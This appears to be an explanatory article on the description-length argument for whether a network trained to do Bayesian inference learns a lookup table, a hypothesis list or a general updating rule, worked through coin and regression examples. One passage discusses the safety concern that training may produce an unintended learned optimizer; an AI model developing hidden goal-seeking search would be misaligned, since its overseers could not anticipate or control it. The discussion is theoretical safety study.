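# The description-length argument that a general inference procedure is the shortest map from datasets to posteriors

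## Datasets, posteriors and description length

In machine learning theory, the description-length argument concerns what a neural network learns when people train it to do Bayesian inference, that is, to turn data into probabilities for competing hypotheses. The network may receive a vast number of different datasets, each with its own correct answer. It could store each answer separately, but the space needed grows with the number of datasets. It could instead store a rule that works out the answer from the data, and the rule's length stays the same however many datasets it covers. If training favours short descriptions, it should produce the rule. How much this establishes depends on what counts as a description and on whether training does favour short ones.

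### Bayes' rule with two coins

A bag holds two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.5, and the other with probability 0.8. Someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it three times and gets three heads.

Each candidate explanation of the data is a *hypothesis*, so here there are two, the fair coin and the biased coin. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in: 0.5 for each coin, since the draw was blind. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.8³ = 0.512 for the biased one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The equal priors cancel, which leaves

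P(biased coin | three heads) = 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125) ≈ 0.80.

This is the *posterior* probability of the biased coin. The *posterior prediction* for the next toss is the average of the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 ≈ 0.74.

The *posterior map* is the function that takes any dataset and returns the posterior. Three tosses have eight possible outcomes, but the posterior depends only on the number of heads. The probability that the coin is biased is about 0.06 after no heads, 0.20 after one, 0.51 after two and 0.80 after three. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the hypotheses. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) uses the standard example of repeated coin tosses, where the exact sequence adds nothing about the coin once the number of tosses and the number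 of heads are known.

### Networks that do inference

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. In the basic design, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. Training makes many small changes to the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error on training examples. A network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, a classical theorem that Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) review in *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift*. So some setting of the weights will approximate a continuous posterior map. The theorem does not establish whether that setting amounts to a stored table or a rule, or whether training will find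 it.

A *transformer* is a network that processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens, which may be pieces of words or, in the toy case, coin tosses. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and the network computes the weights from the content of the sequence. The *context* is the sequence the transformer receives before it makes a prediction.

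Standard methods of Bayesian computation start afresh with every dataset. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for instance, draws a long run of samples from one posterior and must be run again for a new dataset. *Amortized inference* uses one computationally intensive training run to produce a network that returns an approximate posterior or prediction for each new dataset in a single pass. Shreshtth and colleagues give the example of the language model BLOOM, which took more than a million processor-hours to train but can then generate text on a single graphics processor.

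During training, a simulator draws a hypothesis from the prior and generates a dataset from it. The network reads the dataset and outputs a probability for each hypothesis. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the hypothesis the simulator used. Among the simulated runs that show three heads, about 80 per cent come from the biased coin. The average loss over those runs is lowest when the network outputs 0.80 for that coin, so nobody has to calculate a posterior to train it. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) uses this objective in a form that also covers continuous unknowns.

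*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which applies the method to pairs of datasets, states that the approximation is valid only over the range of cases that the training simulator covers. For example, a network that has seen only coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.8 has had no training signal about a coin with a bias of 0.3.

*In-context learning* is the ability of a trained network to learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Large language models can do this, even with patterns that were absent from their training data, according to Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) in *Learning without training*. They also show how fixed weights can behave as if they had changed. Running a transformer block with the context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly modified weights. The learning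 algorithm emerges from training on next-token prediction and is not built in by engineers, which is why Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ask what algorithm it is in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

Amortized inference and in-context learning are closely related. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) puts in-context learners in the same framework as prior-fitted networks, which learn from simulated datasets to predict in a single pass, and notes that the two have the same set-up whenever the context is a list of examples. Suppose a transformer is trained on sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin that the simulator picked at random. If it has learned well, then after three heads it should assign probability 0.74 to another head.

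That output is a posterior prediction, not the posterior itself. With two coins, one can recover the posterior probability of 0.80 from the prediction of 0.74, but in general a single prediction is not enough. Suppose there is a third coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. Certainty about that coin gives the same forecast for the next toss as an even split between the other two. Only forecasts about several tosses distinguish these cases. The chance of two more heads is 0.42 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Good predictions are therefore evidence that a network has the right posterior map, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many different predictions someone has checked.

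### Description length

The *description length* of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in some fixed language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself. An object's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a posterior map, that program must return the right posterior for every dataset it may receive.

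The length of the shortest program for an object depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Given the shortest Java program for an object, a Lisp programmer can write a Java compiler in Lisp and attach the program to it. The object's complexity in Lisp therefore exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the compiler, whatever the object is. Grünwald and Vitányi infer that the theory is inherently asymptotic. It supports claims about how length grows, but few about the exact length of one small object. A table that grows without limit eventually becomes longer than a fixed algorithm in every language, but which of two short algorithms is shorter may depend on the language.

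The second limit is that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so no program can return it for every input. A compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound because it produces one description, but in general nobody can prove that no shorter one exists. Writing out an algorithm and a table is enough to show that the algorithm is shorter, but showing that it is the *shortest* posterior map is much harder.

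Learning from data brings in a further cost, because a short description that fits badly is of little use. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, handles this with a *two-part code*. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number that describe the data with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ P(D | H), so likelier data cost fewer bits. Three heads cost 3 bits under the fair coin and about 0.97 bits under the biased one. If it takes one bit to name either coin, the totals are 4 and 1.97. The gap of about 2.03 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 4.1, and 4.1 to 1 is exactly the odds that Bayes' rule gives in favour of the biased coin. With codes that match the priors, to compare code lengths is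 to compare posteriors.

The same code applies one level up. In the coin example, H is a coin and D is three tosses. In the description-length argument, H is the entire posterior map that a network computes, and D is its training set, perhaps millions of toss sequences. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) gives the expected total for a predictor as a fixed model cost plus N times the average number of excess bits per example, where N is the number of training examples. The predictor with the lowest total can therefore change with the size of the training set. If one map takes 1,000 bits more to describe than its rival but saves a hundredth of a bit per example, it has the lower total once N passes 100,000. The two-part code thus favours short maps when data are scarce and accurate ones when data are plentiful, rather than always favouring the shortest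 map.

The first term is hard to define for an actual network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that encoding the weights requires rounding them to a chosen precision, and that this choice shifts the balance between the two terms. Counting a fixed 16 bits per weight doesn't help, because it assigns the same length to every function that a given network can compute, including both the table and the rule. A useful code has to give some weight settings shorter encodings than others, or else measure the function rather than the weights.

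*Simplicity bias* connects this argument to training. It is the tendency of training to settle on functions with short descriptions when several fit the data, and Marty and colleagues call it well documented. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes this bias in its mathematical model of training. The model gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the predictor's estimated Kolmogorov complexity and β is fitted to the trained networks, so more complex predictors have lower prior probability. Theorems show that a learner that minimises a two-part code eventually finds the true distribution if it is among the candidates. Gradient-based training is a different procedure, and the claim that it approximates this one is empirical.

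Even if training does prefer simple functions, it is a further and questionable step to say that these functions will do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that classical learning theory provably links good generalization to the simplicity of a whole *class* of models, while recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of the *individual* model that training returns. They say that no comparable theorem supports this appeal, and that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption.

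### Five forms of the posterior map

A posterior map can take at least five forms, which differ in what they store and what they calculate.

| Form | What it contains | In the coin case |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | A posterior for every possible dataset, with no computation beyond lookup | Eight entries for three tosses |
| Summary table | A posterior for every value of a summary that keeps all the relevant information | Four entries, for zero to three heads |
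| Hypothesis list | Particular hypotheses, plus Bayes' rule to weigh them | The numbers 0.5 and 0.8, their priors and the rule |
| Family formula | A compact update rule that is correct for one whole family of hypotheses | For a coin whose chance of heads may be anything from 0 to 1: predict heads with probability (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) |
| General engine | A procedure that takes a description of any hypothesis space, together with a dataset, and returns the posterior | Receives "two coins, 0.5 and 0.8, equally likely" along with the tosses |

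Experiments mostly compare the hypothesis list, which Wurgaft and colleagues call the memorizing predictor, with the family formula, which they call the generalizing predictor. One of their settings extends the coin case to urns that hold balls of several types. The memorizing predictor averages over the urns in the training set, weighting each by its posterior. The generalizing predictor uses the observed frequencies, with a small constant added to each count, and stores no urns.

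The other common setting is linear regression. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, each task is a hidden vector **w**, and the network receives inputs **x** with outputs y = **w**·**x** plus noise of variance σ². The hypothesis list stores all M training vectors and averages them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is that vector's sum of squared errors on the examples so far. The family formula is ridge regression, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y contain the inputs and outputs of those examples and I is the identity matrix. It stores no training vectors, so its length does not depend on M.

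In the two-coin problem, the full table, the summary table and the hypothesis list give the same posterior for every dataset and differ only in length and in the amount of computation they require. The family formula in the table gives different posteriors because it assumes a different prior. After three heads, it predicts another head with probability 4/5, whereas the correct probability for the two coins is 0.74. Comparing a table with a hypothesis list therefore requires only their lengths. A comparison that includes the family formula must also account for its poorer fit to sequences from those two coins, and the two-part code does this.

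The general engine would give the right answer in either problem if it received the right description. That description also takes bits, which either the user supplies with each query or the network stores. Ko and Domke have built a partial example, a network that reads a list of a statistical model's components along with the observations and returns an approximate posterior in one pass. After a correction step that takes little compute, it matches much longer runs of standard methods. It is still far from fully general. Its answers are always Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, its training covered at most 16 unknown quantities, and a new type of likelihood requires further training of a small added module. The network is evidence that a network can hold something like an engine, but weak evidence that ordinary training on data would produce one, because its designers gave it the model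 description as an input and trained it on many models.

Safety researchers ask which form training produces because a system meant only to estimate probabilities, such as the proposed Scientist AI, might come to contain a powerful learned algorithm. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warn more generally in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training may produce a powerful optimization procedure that no programmer intended.

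A system can perform inference without seeking goals. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through options for those that score high on an explicit objective, and they note that a learned algorithm need not be one. Applying Bayes' rule takes only multiplication and division, with no such search. Some approximate methods do search. Variational inference, for example, adjusts an approximate posterior until it fits, and *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, uses it as an example of direct optimization. A network that ran such a method internally would arguably count as an optimizer, but its objective would be the fit of a probability distribution, not any outcome in the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*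 on the same distinction, between predicting what agents will do and being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects.

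## The counting argument: a table of answers against an updating algorithm

The description-length argument goes back to a short passage in which Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might produce a network that searches for solutions. They start with tasks that demand a complex *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every input. They think training generally leans towards less complex policies, so it should lean towards a compressed version of whatever policy the task demands. One way to compress a policy is to use the general structure of the task to work out each output, instead of storing the correct output for every input. Their main example is search, where the network encodes a way of finding good moves rather than the moves themselves.

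Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network that must output a path through a maze from start to finish. The training environment contains only one maze, which is long and complicated. Writing down every turn takes many bits, whereas a general path-finding algorithm is fairly short. If training selects for short descriptions, it might find a program that solves all mazes, even though it used only one. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where details vary widely but a single high-level strategy works throughout, as in chess and Go. They add that a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit from compression at all.

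A table of posteriors resembles chess more than noise, because every entry follows from the same prior and likelihood. If those two are short, there must be a short rule that generates the entries. In the maze example, the path-finding algorithm is shorter than the stored answer because even a single answer is long. But a posterior over a handful of hypotheses is short however much data went into it, so if the network had to answer for only one dataset, storing the answer would give the shortest description. The argument for posteriors therefore needs either many datasets or a hypothesis space so large that a single posterior is long.

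Restated for posteriors, it runs as follows.

1. Training demands accurate posteriors, or predictions based on them, for N different datasets.
2. A table of posteriors needs at least b bits for each dataset, so its length is at least bN.
3. An updating algorithm has a length c that does not depend on N.
4. So the algorithm is shorter than the table once N exceeds c/b.
5. No other map that fits the training data is shorter than the algorithm.
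6. Training settles on the shortest map that fits.
7. So if N exceeds c/b, training produces the updating algorithm.

Comparing the table with the algorithm is a matter of arithmetic, although the figure for b needs care. Hubinger and colleagues are cautious about the claim that training settles on the shortest map. They find a learned optimizer more plausible when a hypothetical training procedure looks for the shortest source code, and say the case is less clear for realistic procedures. The conclusion is also weaker than the claim that training yields a *general* inference procedure, because the algorithm in this argument only has to handle one inference problem.

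### A coin with nine possible biases

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is one of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, with all nine values equally likely beforehand. A posterior is nine probabilities that add up to one, so storing eight of them is enough. At 8 bits each, they take 64 bits. Twenty flips can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, so a table with one row for each sequence takes about 67 million bits. A sequence read as a binary number gives its row number, so the table doesn't need to store the sequences.

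The algorithm takes h heads and t tails, computes θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ for each bias θ, and divides each result by the total. We can allow it 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of ordinary text, which is about twice what a Python function needs, not counting the Python interpreter. The full table for n flips takes 64 × 2ⁿ bits, which is 1,024 bits for four flips and 2,048 for five. The algorithm is therefore shorter from five flips on, and each further flip doubles the size of the table.

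The post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* compresses the table as far as possible by giving the most common entries the shortest codewords, and finds that it still grows with the number of entries. In the coin case, the million rows contain only 21 different posteriors, one for each possible number of heads. The best code of this type averages about 3.2 bits a row, which shrinks the table from 67 million bits to about 3.4 million, but the table still doubles in size with each flip.

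The posterior depends only on the number of heads, so a table indexed by that number needs only n + 1 rows for n flips and no longer doubles in size with each flip. For 20 flips it takes 21 × 64 = 1,344 bits, which is shorter than the algorithm. From 31 flips on, when it has 32 rows and takes 2,048 bits, the table is longer, ignoring the small piece of code that counts the heads. Nearly all of the original table's 67 million bits came from giving every dataset its own row. When many datasets share an answer, the number of possible datasets is a poor guide to how many bits the answers need. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the general point that if a program may process its input before looking anything up, the number of distinct outputs is the safer basis for a lower bound.

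The crossovers also depend on seemingly minor assumptions. A transformer makes a prediction after every flip, so it needs posteriors for all the shorter sequences as well. A summary table covering every length up to n has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows, and it is longer than the algorithm from 7 flips on instead of 31. If the algorithm takes 1,000 bits, it is shorter than the full table from 4 flips and shorter than the single-length summary table from 15. If it takes 20,000 bits, which is not unreasonable for a rule encoded in network weights, the crossovers are at 9 and 312 flips. Making the algorithm ten times longer barely raises the crossover with the full table, but raises the crossover with the single-length summary table about tenfold.

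Even the figure of 312 assumes a table that writes out every row. After many hundreds of flips, the posterior is close to certainty about one bias for most head counts, so at 8 bits per number most rows duplicate others. Rows differ from their neighbours only near the boundaries between adjacent biases, which leaves roughly 200 distinct rows however many flips there are. If a table for one fixed number of flips stores each distinct row once, its length levels off near 13,000 bits as that number grows, and a 20,000-bit algorithm would in practice never become shorter than the table.

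A table works unusually well for the coin because a single count summarises the data. In linear regression with eight inputs and known noise, the posterior over the hidden vector depends on the data only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, which contain 36 and 8 distinct numbers. At 8 bits each, these 44 numbers can take up to 2³⁵² combinations of values, or about 10¹⁰⁶. A summary table of that size is impossible, while ridge regression takes a line or two of code. The counting argument therefore gets stronger as the best summary of the data needs more independent numbers, and it is weak when one or two are enough.

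### Tables too large to exist

Philosophers debating whether behaviour is enough for intelligence have argued for decades about the size of lookup tables. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that if the test has a maximum length, a large enough table of stored replies could pass it without any intelligence. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, objects that such a table may be physically impossible. In his example, a book listing the answer to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the universe, whereas instructions for column addition would fit in a pamphlet. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses this type of objection to estimate how long a test a memorizing machine could pass.

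This helps the description-length argument because size can rule out a table without any assumption about which solutions training tends to produce. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each holds 16 million bits. The compressed full table for 30 flips needs about 3.8 billion, so if this network gives the right posterior for every sequence of 30 flips, it isn't storing the posteriors one by one. It could still hold the summary table, which takes only 1,984 bits and is the more interesting rival to an updating algorithm.

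Levesque also considers a partial book, with 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ answers, and rejects it because a list chosen at random would almost never be in it. Coin data are less evenly spread. With the nine biases equally likely, 3 per cent of simulated 20-flip datasets are either all heads or all tails. A table of 2,000 bits has room for 23 rows if each row also specifies its sequence, and the 23 likeliest sequences make up about 7 per cent of simulated datasets. That is far more than Levesque's "essentially zero", but the table still has no answer for the other 93 per cent, while an algorithm of the same length gets every case right. A partial table can be a sensible compromise only if the data are much more heavily concentrated on a few cases.

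His pamphlet also contains a table, with the sums of all pairs of single digits. Someone who memorised the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers could work through the columns two at a time, but would need 10,000 entries instead of 100. In binary, four entries are enough. Levesque counts all of these as addition, even an extreme version with 10²⁰ stored sums. A program for the nine biases can also trade table size against computation. Because the biases are symmetrical around 0.5, the posterior after h heads is the mirror image of the posterior after h tails, so half of the summary table is enough, and the crossover with the 2,000-bit algorithm moves from 31 flips to 62. Programs can therefore combine tables and algorithms, and a preference for short descriptions would favour whichever combination is shortest.

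### An upper bound on the length of the posterior map

The count so far has relied on an invented figure of 2,000 bits. One can say something more general about the length of the algorithm. Grünwald and Vitányi extend Kolmogorov complexity from strings to functions by giving the program the required precision as an input, so that even a map whose outputs are real numbers can have a finite complexity K. The bound is

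K(posterior map) ≤ K(prior) + K(likelihood) + K(Bayes routine) + constant.

A program for the posterior map can be built from three pieces: the shortest program that returns the prior probability of any hypothesis, the shortest program that returns the probability of any dataset under any hypothesis, and a routine that combines their results. For each hypothesis, the routine calls both programs and multiplies the two results. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The shortest program for the posterior map can't be longer than this one. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the routine can stop once the remaining prior probability is too small to affect the answer at the requested precision.

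The constant covers the instructions that connect the pieces. The joined program also has to show where one piece ends and the next begins, so Grünwald and Vitányi require programs to mark their own end, which adds at most about 2 log₂ n bits to an arbitrary string of n bits. Their additivity theorem permits a slightly tighter bound, because the complexity of a pair equals, up to a constant, the complexity of the first object plus that of the second *given the shortest program for the first*. In the coin case, the prior and the likelihood refer to the same nine biases, so a good program lists them once.

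The right-hand side does not depend on the number of datasets, or even on the number of flips, since the program can count the flips it receives. Premise 3 requires this independence, which holds for any prior and likelihood that a program can compute.

However, the right-hand side does depend on the hypotheses. The nine biases have a pattern, so a program can generate them from the formula k/10. A thousand biases with no pattern, at 16 bits each, would add 16,000 bits to the description of the prior. The bound therefore guarantees a short algorithm only for hypothesis spaces that have short descriptions. If the hypotheses are arbitrary, the algorithm consists of Bayes' rule and a list of the hypotheses, which grows with their number just as the table grows with the number of answers. The bound also does not count running time, so the program may be slow.

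### From short to shortest

The shortest posterior map may be far shorter than an upper bound on its length, and it need not contain a model of the data. Suppose each coin flip comes with a photograph of the room that is unrelated to the coin. A complete likelihood has to assign probabilities to the photographs, which could take millions of bits. Those probabilities are the same under every bias, so they cancel when Bayes' rule divides by the total. The posterior map can therefore ignore the photographs, and a program that computed the whole likelihood would be much longer than necessary.

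Generality can also make a description longer. The family formula for a coin with any bias from 0 to 1, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), takes a few dozen characters. For this single family, a general engine that produced the same forecast would be longer, because it would need a language for describing hypothesis spaces, a method for computing with any space described in that language, and a description of this particular space.

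The engine can be shorter only when the network must handle many families. Suppose the engine takes 20,000 bits, each family's formula takes 500, and describing a family to the engine takes 100. For m families, the formulas take 500m bits and the engine with its descriptions takes 20,000 + 100m, so the engine is shorter once m exceeds 50. Neither total depends on the number of datasets from each family. This is the original counting argument with families in place of datasets and formulas in place of stored answers. It has the same weakness, because the formulas may share parts and together take fewer than 500m bits. And if describing a family takes as many bits as its formula, the engine is never shorter.

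A result in Gregory Chaitin's 1996 lecture *Elegant Lisp Programs* leaves little room for proving that some posterior map is the shortest. Chaitin calls a LISP program *elegant* if no smaller program has the same output. If N is the number of characters in the smallest LISP program that generates the theorems of a sound system of axioms and rules of inference, that system cannot prove that any particular program of more than N + 410 characters is elegant.

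The proof builds a program that contains the axiom system and 410 characters of further code. This program searches the system's theorems for one stating that some program larger than itself is elegant, then runs that larger program and returns its output. But then a smaller program has the same output as an elegant one, which contradicts the definition of elegance. Since the axiom system proves no falsehoods, no such theorem exists. The same construction works for functions as well as outputs. The searching program can run the larger program on whatever dataset it receives, and it would then compute the same posterior map with fewer characters.

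The number 410 should not be given much weight, because it is specific to a version of LISP that Chaitin designed for the purpose. In a closely related theorem, an axiom system cannot prove of any specific object that its complexity exceeds a certain limit. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that this limit depends on how one numbers the possible machines, and that for any given axiom system, a contrived but legitimate numbering reduces it to zero. Raatikainen concludes that the limit does not measure the strength of the axioms, contrary to the usual reading. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls the barrier "surprisingly low", but its precise location depends on the choice of language.

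Chaitin's theorem leaves open whether someone could prove that the coin's 2,000-bit algorithm is minimal, because the algorithm has only 250 characters, fewer than the wrapper alone. Such a proof would have to rule out nearly 2²⁰⁰⁰ shorter programs, including some that run forever. The theorem does apply to a map the size of a neural network, since a description of several million bits is far above the barrier for any axiom system that fits into a few thousand characters. One shorter program would refute a claim that such a map is minimal, but no proof in such a system can confirm it. This isn't evidence against the general procedure, but it means that, at least for large maps, the premise "no other map is shorter" has to rest on the failure to find a counterexample.

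### What a short description leaves open

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, regardless of the mechanism that computes it. If a network stored the full 67-million-bit table for 20 flips, its function would still have a complexity of at most about 2,000 bits, because a 2,000-bit program computes the same function. So we can't tell whether a trained network contains a rule or a table just from finding that it computes a simple function. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a purely tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be an optimizer, however well it performs.

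The relevance of the counting argument therefore depends on what training's preference for simplicity applies to. If it applies to the weights, a table and a rule that give identical answers can differ in description length, and the argument bears directly on which of them training produces. If it applies to functions, a table and a rule that agree on every input are equally simple, and the preference can distinguish them only by their answers on datasets that the table doesn't cover. A training set of 10,000 sequences contains fewer than 1 per cent of the possible 20-flip sequences, and a preference for simple functions would favour networks that continue the pattern correctly on the other 99 per cent. That would be good evidence of correct updating on new data, but it wouldn't show how the network computes its answers.

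The nine-bias coin shows that the mechanism can be hard to classify even when every weight is known. The posterior probability of a bias θ is proportional to exp(h ln θ + t ln(1 − θ)). A network that has counted the heads and tails can compute this with 18 weights, two for each bias, followed by the standard step that turns scores into probabilities. At 16 bits per weight, that takes 288 bits, fewer than a summary table needs for five flips. "A small table of logarithms" and "Bayes' rule" are both fair descriptions of those weights. Levesque suggests that people credit someone with knowing how to add when the procedure extends easily to longer lists of numbers. By that standard, the 18 weights perform inference, since they work for any number of flips. But a tenth bias would require two new weights, and a coin whose bias drifts over time would require a different network.

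## How large and how compositional the hypothesis space must be

The coin problem has only nine possible biases, so "a list of hypotheses" and "a rule" can describe the same 18 weights. The two can be told apart when there are thousands of hypotheses, because a list grows with every entry and a formula for the whole family does not, so the formula must eventually become shorter. Whether training should then produce the formula also depends on how well each fits the training data.

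### The crossover between a list and a formula

Suppose the training set contains M tasks, each taking b bits to write down. The hypothesis list takes Mb bits, not counting the short routine that applies Bayes' rule to it, and the formula takes F bits. If F is 2,000 and b is 64, which is enough for a vector of eight numbers at 8 bits each, the list is longer than the formula when there are 32 or more tasks.

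But the list also fits the training data slightly better. The formula spreads its prior probability over the whole family, including countless hypotheses that never occur in training, while the list puts all of its prior on tasks that do occur. Say this saves δ bits per training sequence on average. After N sequences, the list has the lower total in the two-part code if

Nδ > Mb − F,

that is, if the bits it has saved exceed its extra length. With 1,000 tasks and 0.1 bits saved per sequence, the list has the lower total after (64,000 − 2,000) / 0.1 = 620,000 sequences. With a million tasks and 0.001 bits saved, it needs about 64 billion.

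More tasks therefore favour the formula, and more training on the same tasks favours the list. When Mb is much larger than F, the condition is roughly that the number of sequences per task, N/M, exceeds b/δ. N/M is 620 in the first case and 64,000 in the second. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, report that small transformers develop the internal directions they use for unfamiliar tasks only when the number of training tasks is large enough. If the total amount of data is fixed, however, adding tasks leaves less data for each, so the effect of more tasks is hard to separate from the effect of less data per task. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), for example, the total stays at 1.2 million prompts while the number of tasks rises from 24 to 192, so the prompts per task fall from 50,000 to 6,250.

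The case for the formula is strongest when every sequence comes from a new task. An entry of b bits in the list can then save at most about b bits on the only sequence that uses it, so the list never saves more bits than it takes to store. Amortized inference with a continuous prior usually works this way, because the simulator draws a new hypothesis for each dataset.

Wurgaft and colleagues derive a condition of the same form from their model of training, except that the evidence for the list grows more slowly than N. They also note that the time until the switch to the list can approach infinity if the list and the formula come to make nearly the same predictions.

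The inequality assumes that a network holds one form or the other, but Yan and colleagues find both in a single small transformer. On sequences from training tasks, its internal state is approximately an average of stored task directions, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. On unfamiliar tasks, it relies on statistics of the context, which it encodes in a nearly perpendicular set of directions. When the list is long, description length gives little reason against holding both forms, since a 2,000-bit formula adds almost nothing to a list of 64 million bits.

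### Why a longer list saves less

Suppose the M training tasks are a random sample from the family. The list's forecasts average over those M tasks, while the formula's average over the whole family. As M grows, the first average approaches the second, so the list saves less and less relative to the formula.

Information theorists have studied this approach under the name *soft covering*. *Soft Covering with High Probability* (Cuff, 2016) states the basic lemma, which is due to Wyner. If a sequence reveals I bits, on average, about the task that produced it, a random list closely reproduces the distribution of the whole family once it has more than about 2^I entries. This threshold becomes sharp as sequences get longer. In Cuff's illustration, I is 2 bits, so the threshold is four entries. Five random entries still match the target curve poorly, and 32 do much better.

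*Almost Exact Analysis of Soft Covering Lemma via Large Deviation* (Yassaee, 2019) measures the mismatch by relative entropy, which here is exactly the saving δ. With a single task, the expected saving is I. It falls as M grows, roughly as 1/M once the list is long enough. While M is far below 2^I, a sequence almost always identifies its task. Specifying that task takes log₂ M bits with the list and about I bits with the formula, so the saving is about I − log₂ M. Once M is well above 2^I, several entries fit any given sequence about equally well, and it hardly matters which of them are on the list.

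Twenty flips of a coin whose bias may be anything from 0 to 1 reveal only about 1.65 bits about the bias. The expected saving is therefore about 1.65 bits for a list of one coin, about 0.02 bits for a hundred coins and 0.002 for a thousand. In linear regression with eight inputs, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, by contrast, a sequence reveals about 22 bits about the hidden vector. With a list of 1,000 random vectors, the saving is still about 12 bits per sequence, and it becomes small only when the list has several million entries.

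| Case | Tasks | Bits saved per sequence | Sequences before the list has the lower total | Sequences per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers, few tasks | 1,000 | 0.1 | 620,000 | 620 |
| Round numbers, many tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 64 billion | 64,000 |
| Coin, 20 flips | 1,000 | 0.0022 | 28 million | 28,000 |
| Regression, 16 examples | 1,000 | 12 | 5,000 | 5 |

The last two rows have the same number of tasks, but their crossovers differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Which form is shorter therefore depends on how informative each dataset is, as well as on the size of the hypothesis space. This is a problem for the counting argument, because regression was the case in which a table of posteriors was infeasible. The rich data that make it impossible to store a posterior for every dataset also make it worthwhile to store hypotheses.

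The figure of 5,000 assumes an ideal learner that always chooses the option with the lowest total. A real network trained by gradient descent would learn less from each sequence and take much longer to reach the list. The million-task row assumes a saving that favors the list. If the saving instead fell as 1/M from 0.1 bits, it would be 0.0001 bits at a million tasks, and the list would need 640 billion sequences. The required number of sequences would then grow with the square of the number of tasks.

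### Work done in training and work done at run time

Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar kind of threshold without counting description length. Their toy model compares search during training with search inside the trained system when it is given a particular case. For a posterior map, search inside the system would correspond to updating on the dataset at hand.

An environment has N instances (N no longer counts training sequences), and each instance requires a completely distinct policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total, where one bit cuts the set of candidates in half. The learned algorithm does x further bits of work on whichever instance it meets, and training must spend f(x) bits to find an algorithm that can do this. Training spreads what is left over all N instances, so each instance gets

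(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible.

If f(x) = cx, the expression becomes P/N + x(1 − c/N), which increases with x exactly when N exceeds c. For example, if P = 10,000 and c = 50, training can supply at most 200 bits of run-time work. With ten instances, tuning alone gives each 1,000 bits, more than the 200 available at run time. With 1,000 instances, tuning gives each only ten bits, so it is better to use all of P for the run-time algorithm. The two options are equal at 50 instances.

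In the toy model, longer training does not favor the stored policies again, because the condition N > c does not include P and any extra optimization can go to either use at the same rate. Under the crossover inequality, longer training does favor the list of hypotheses again, because the list has a fixed length that its savings eventually exceed.

The result is all-or-nothing because f is linear. With f(x) = x², the best x is N/2 as long as training can supply the bits it requires, so run-time work increases gradually with diversity. An algorithm may also need many bits before it does anything useful. If the first working version needs 2,000 bits on top of cx, training can supply enough bits for only 160 bits of run-time work, and the threshold rises from 50 instances to about 63.

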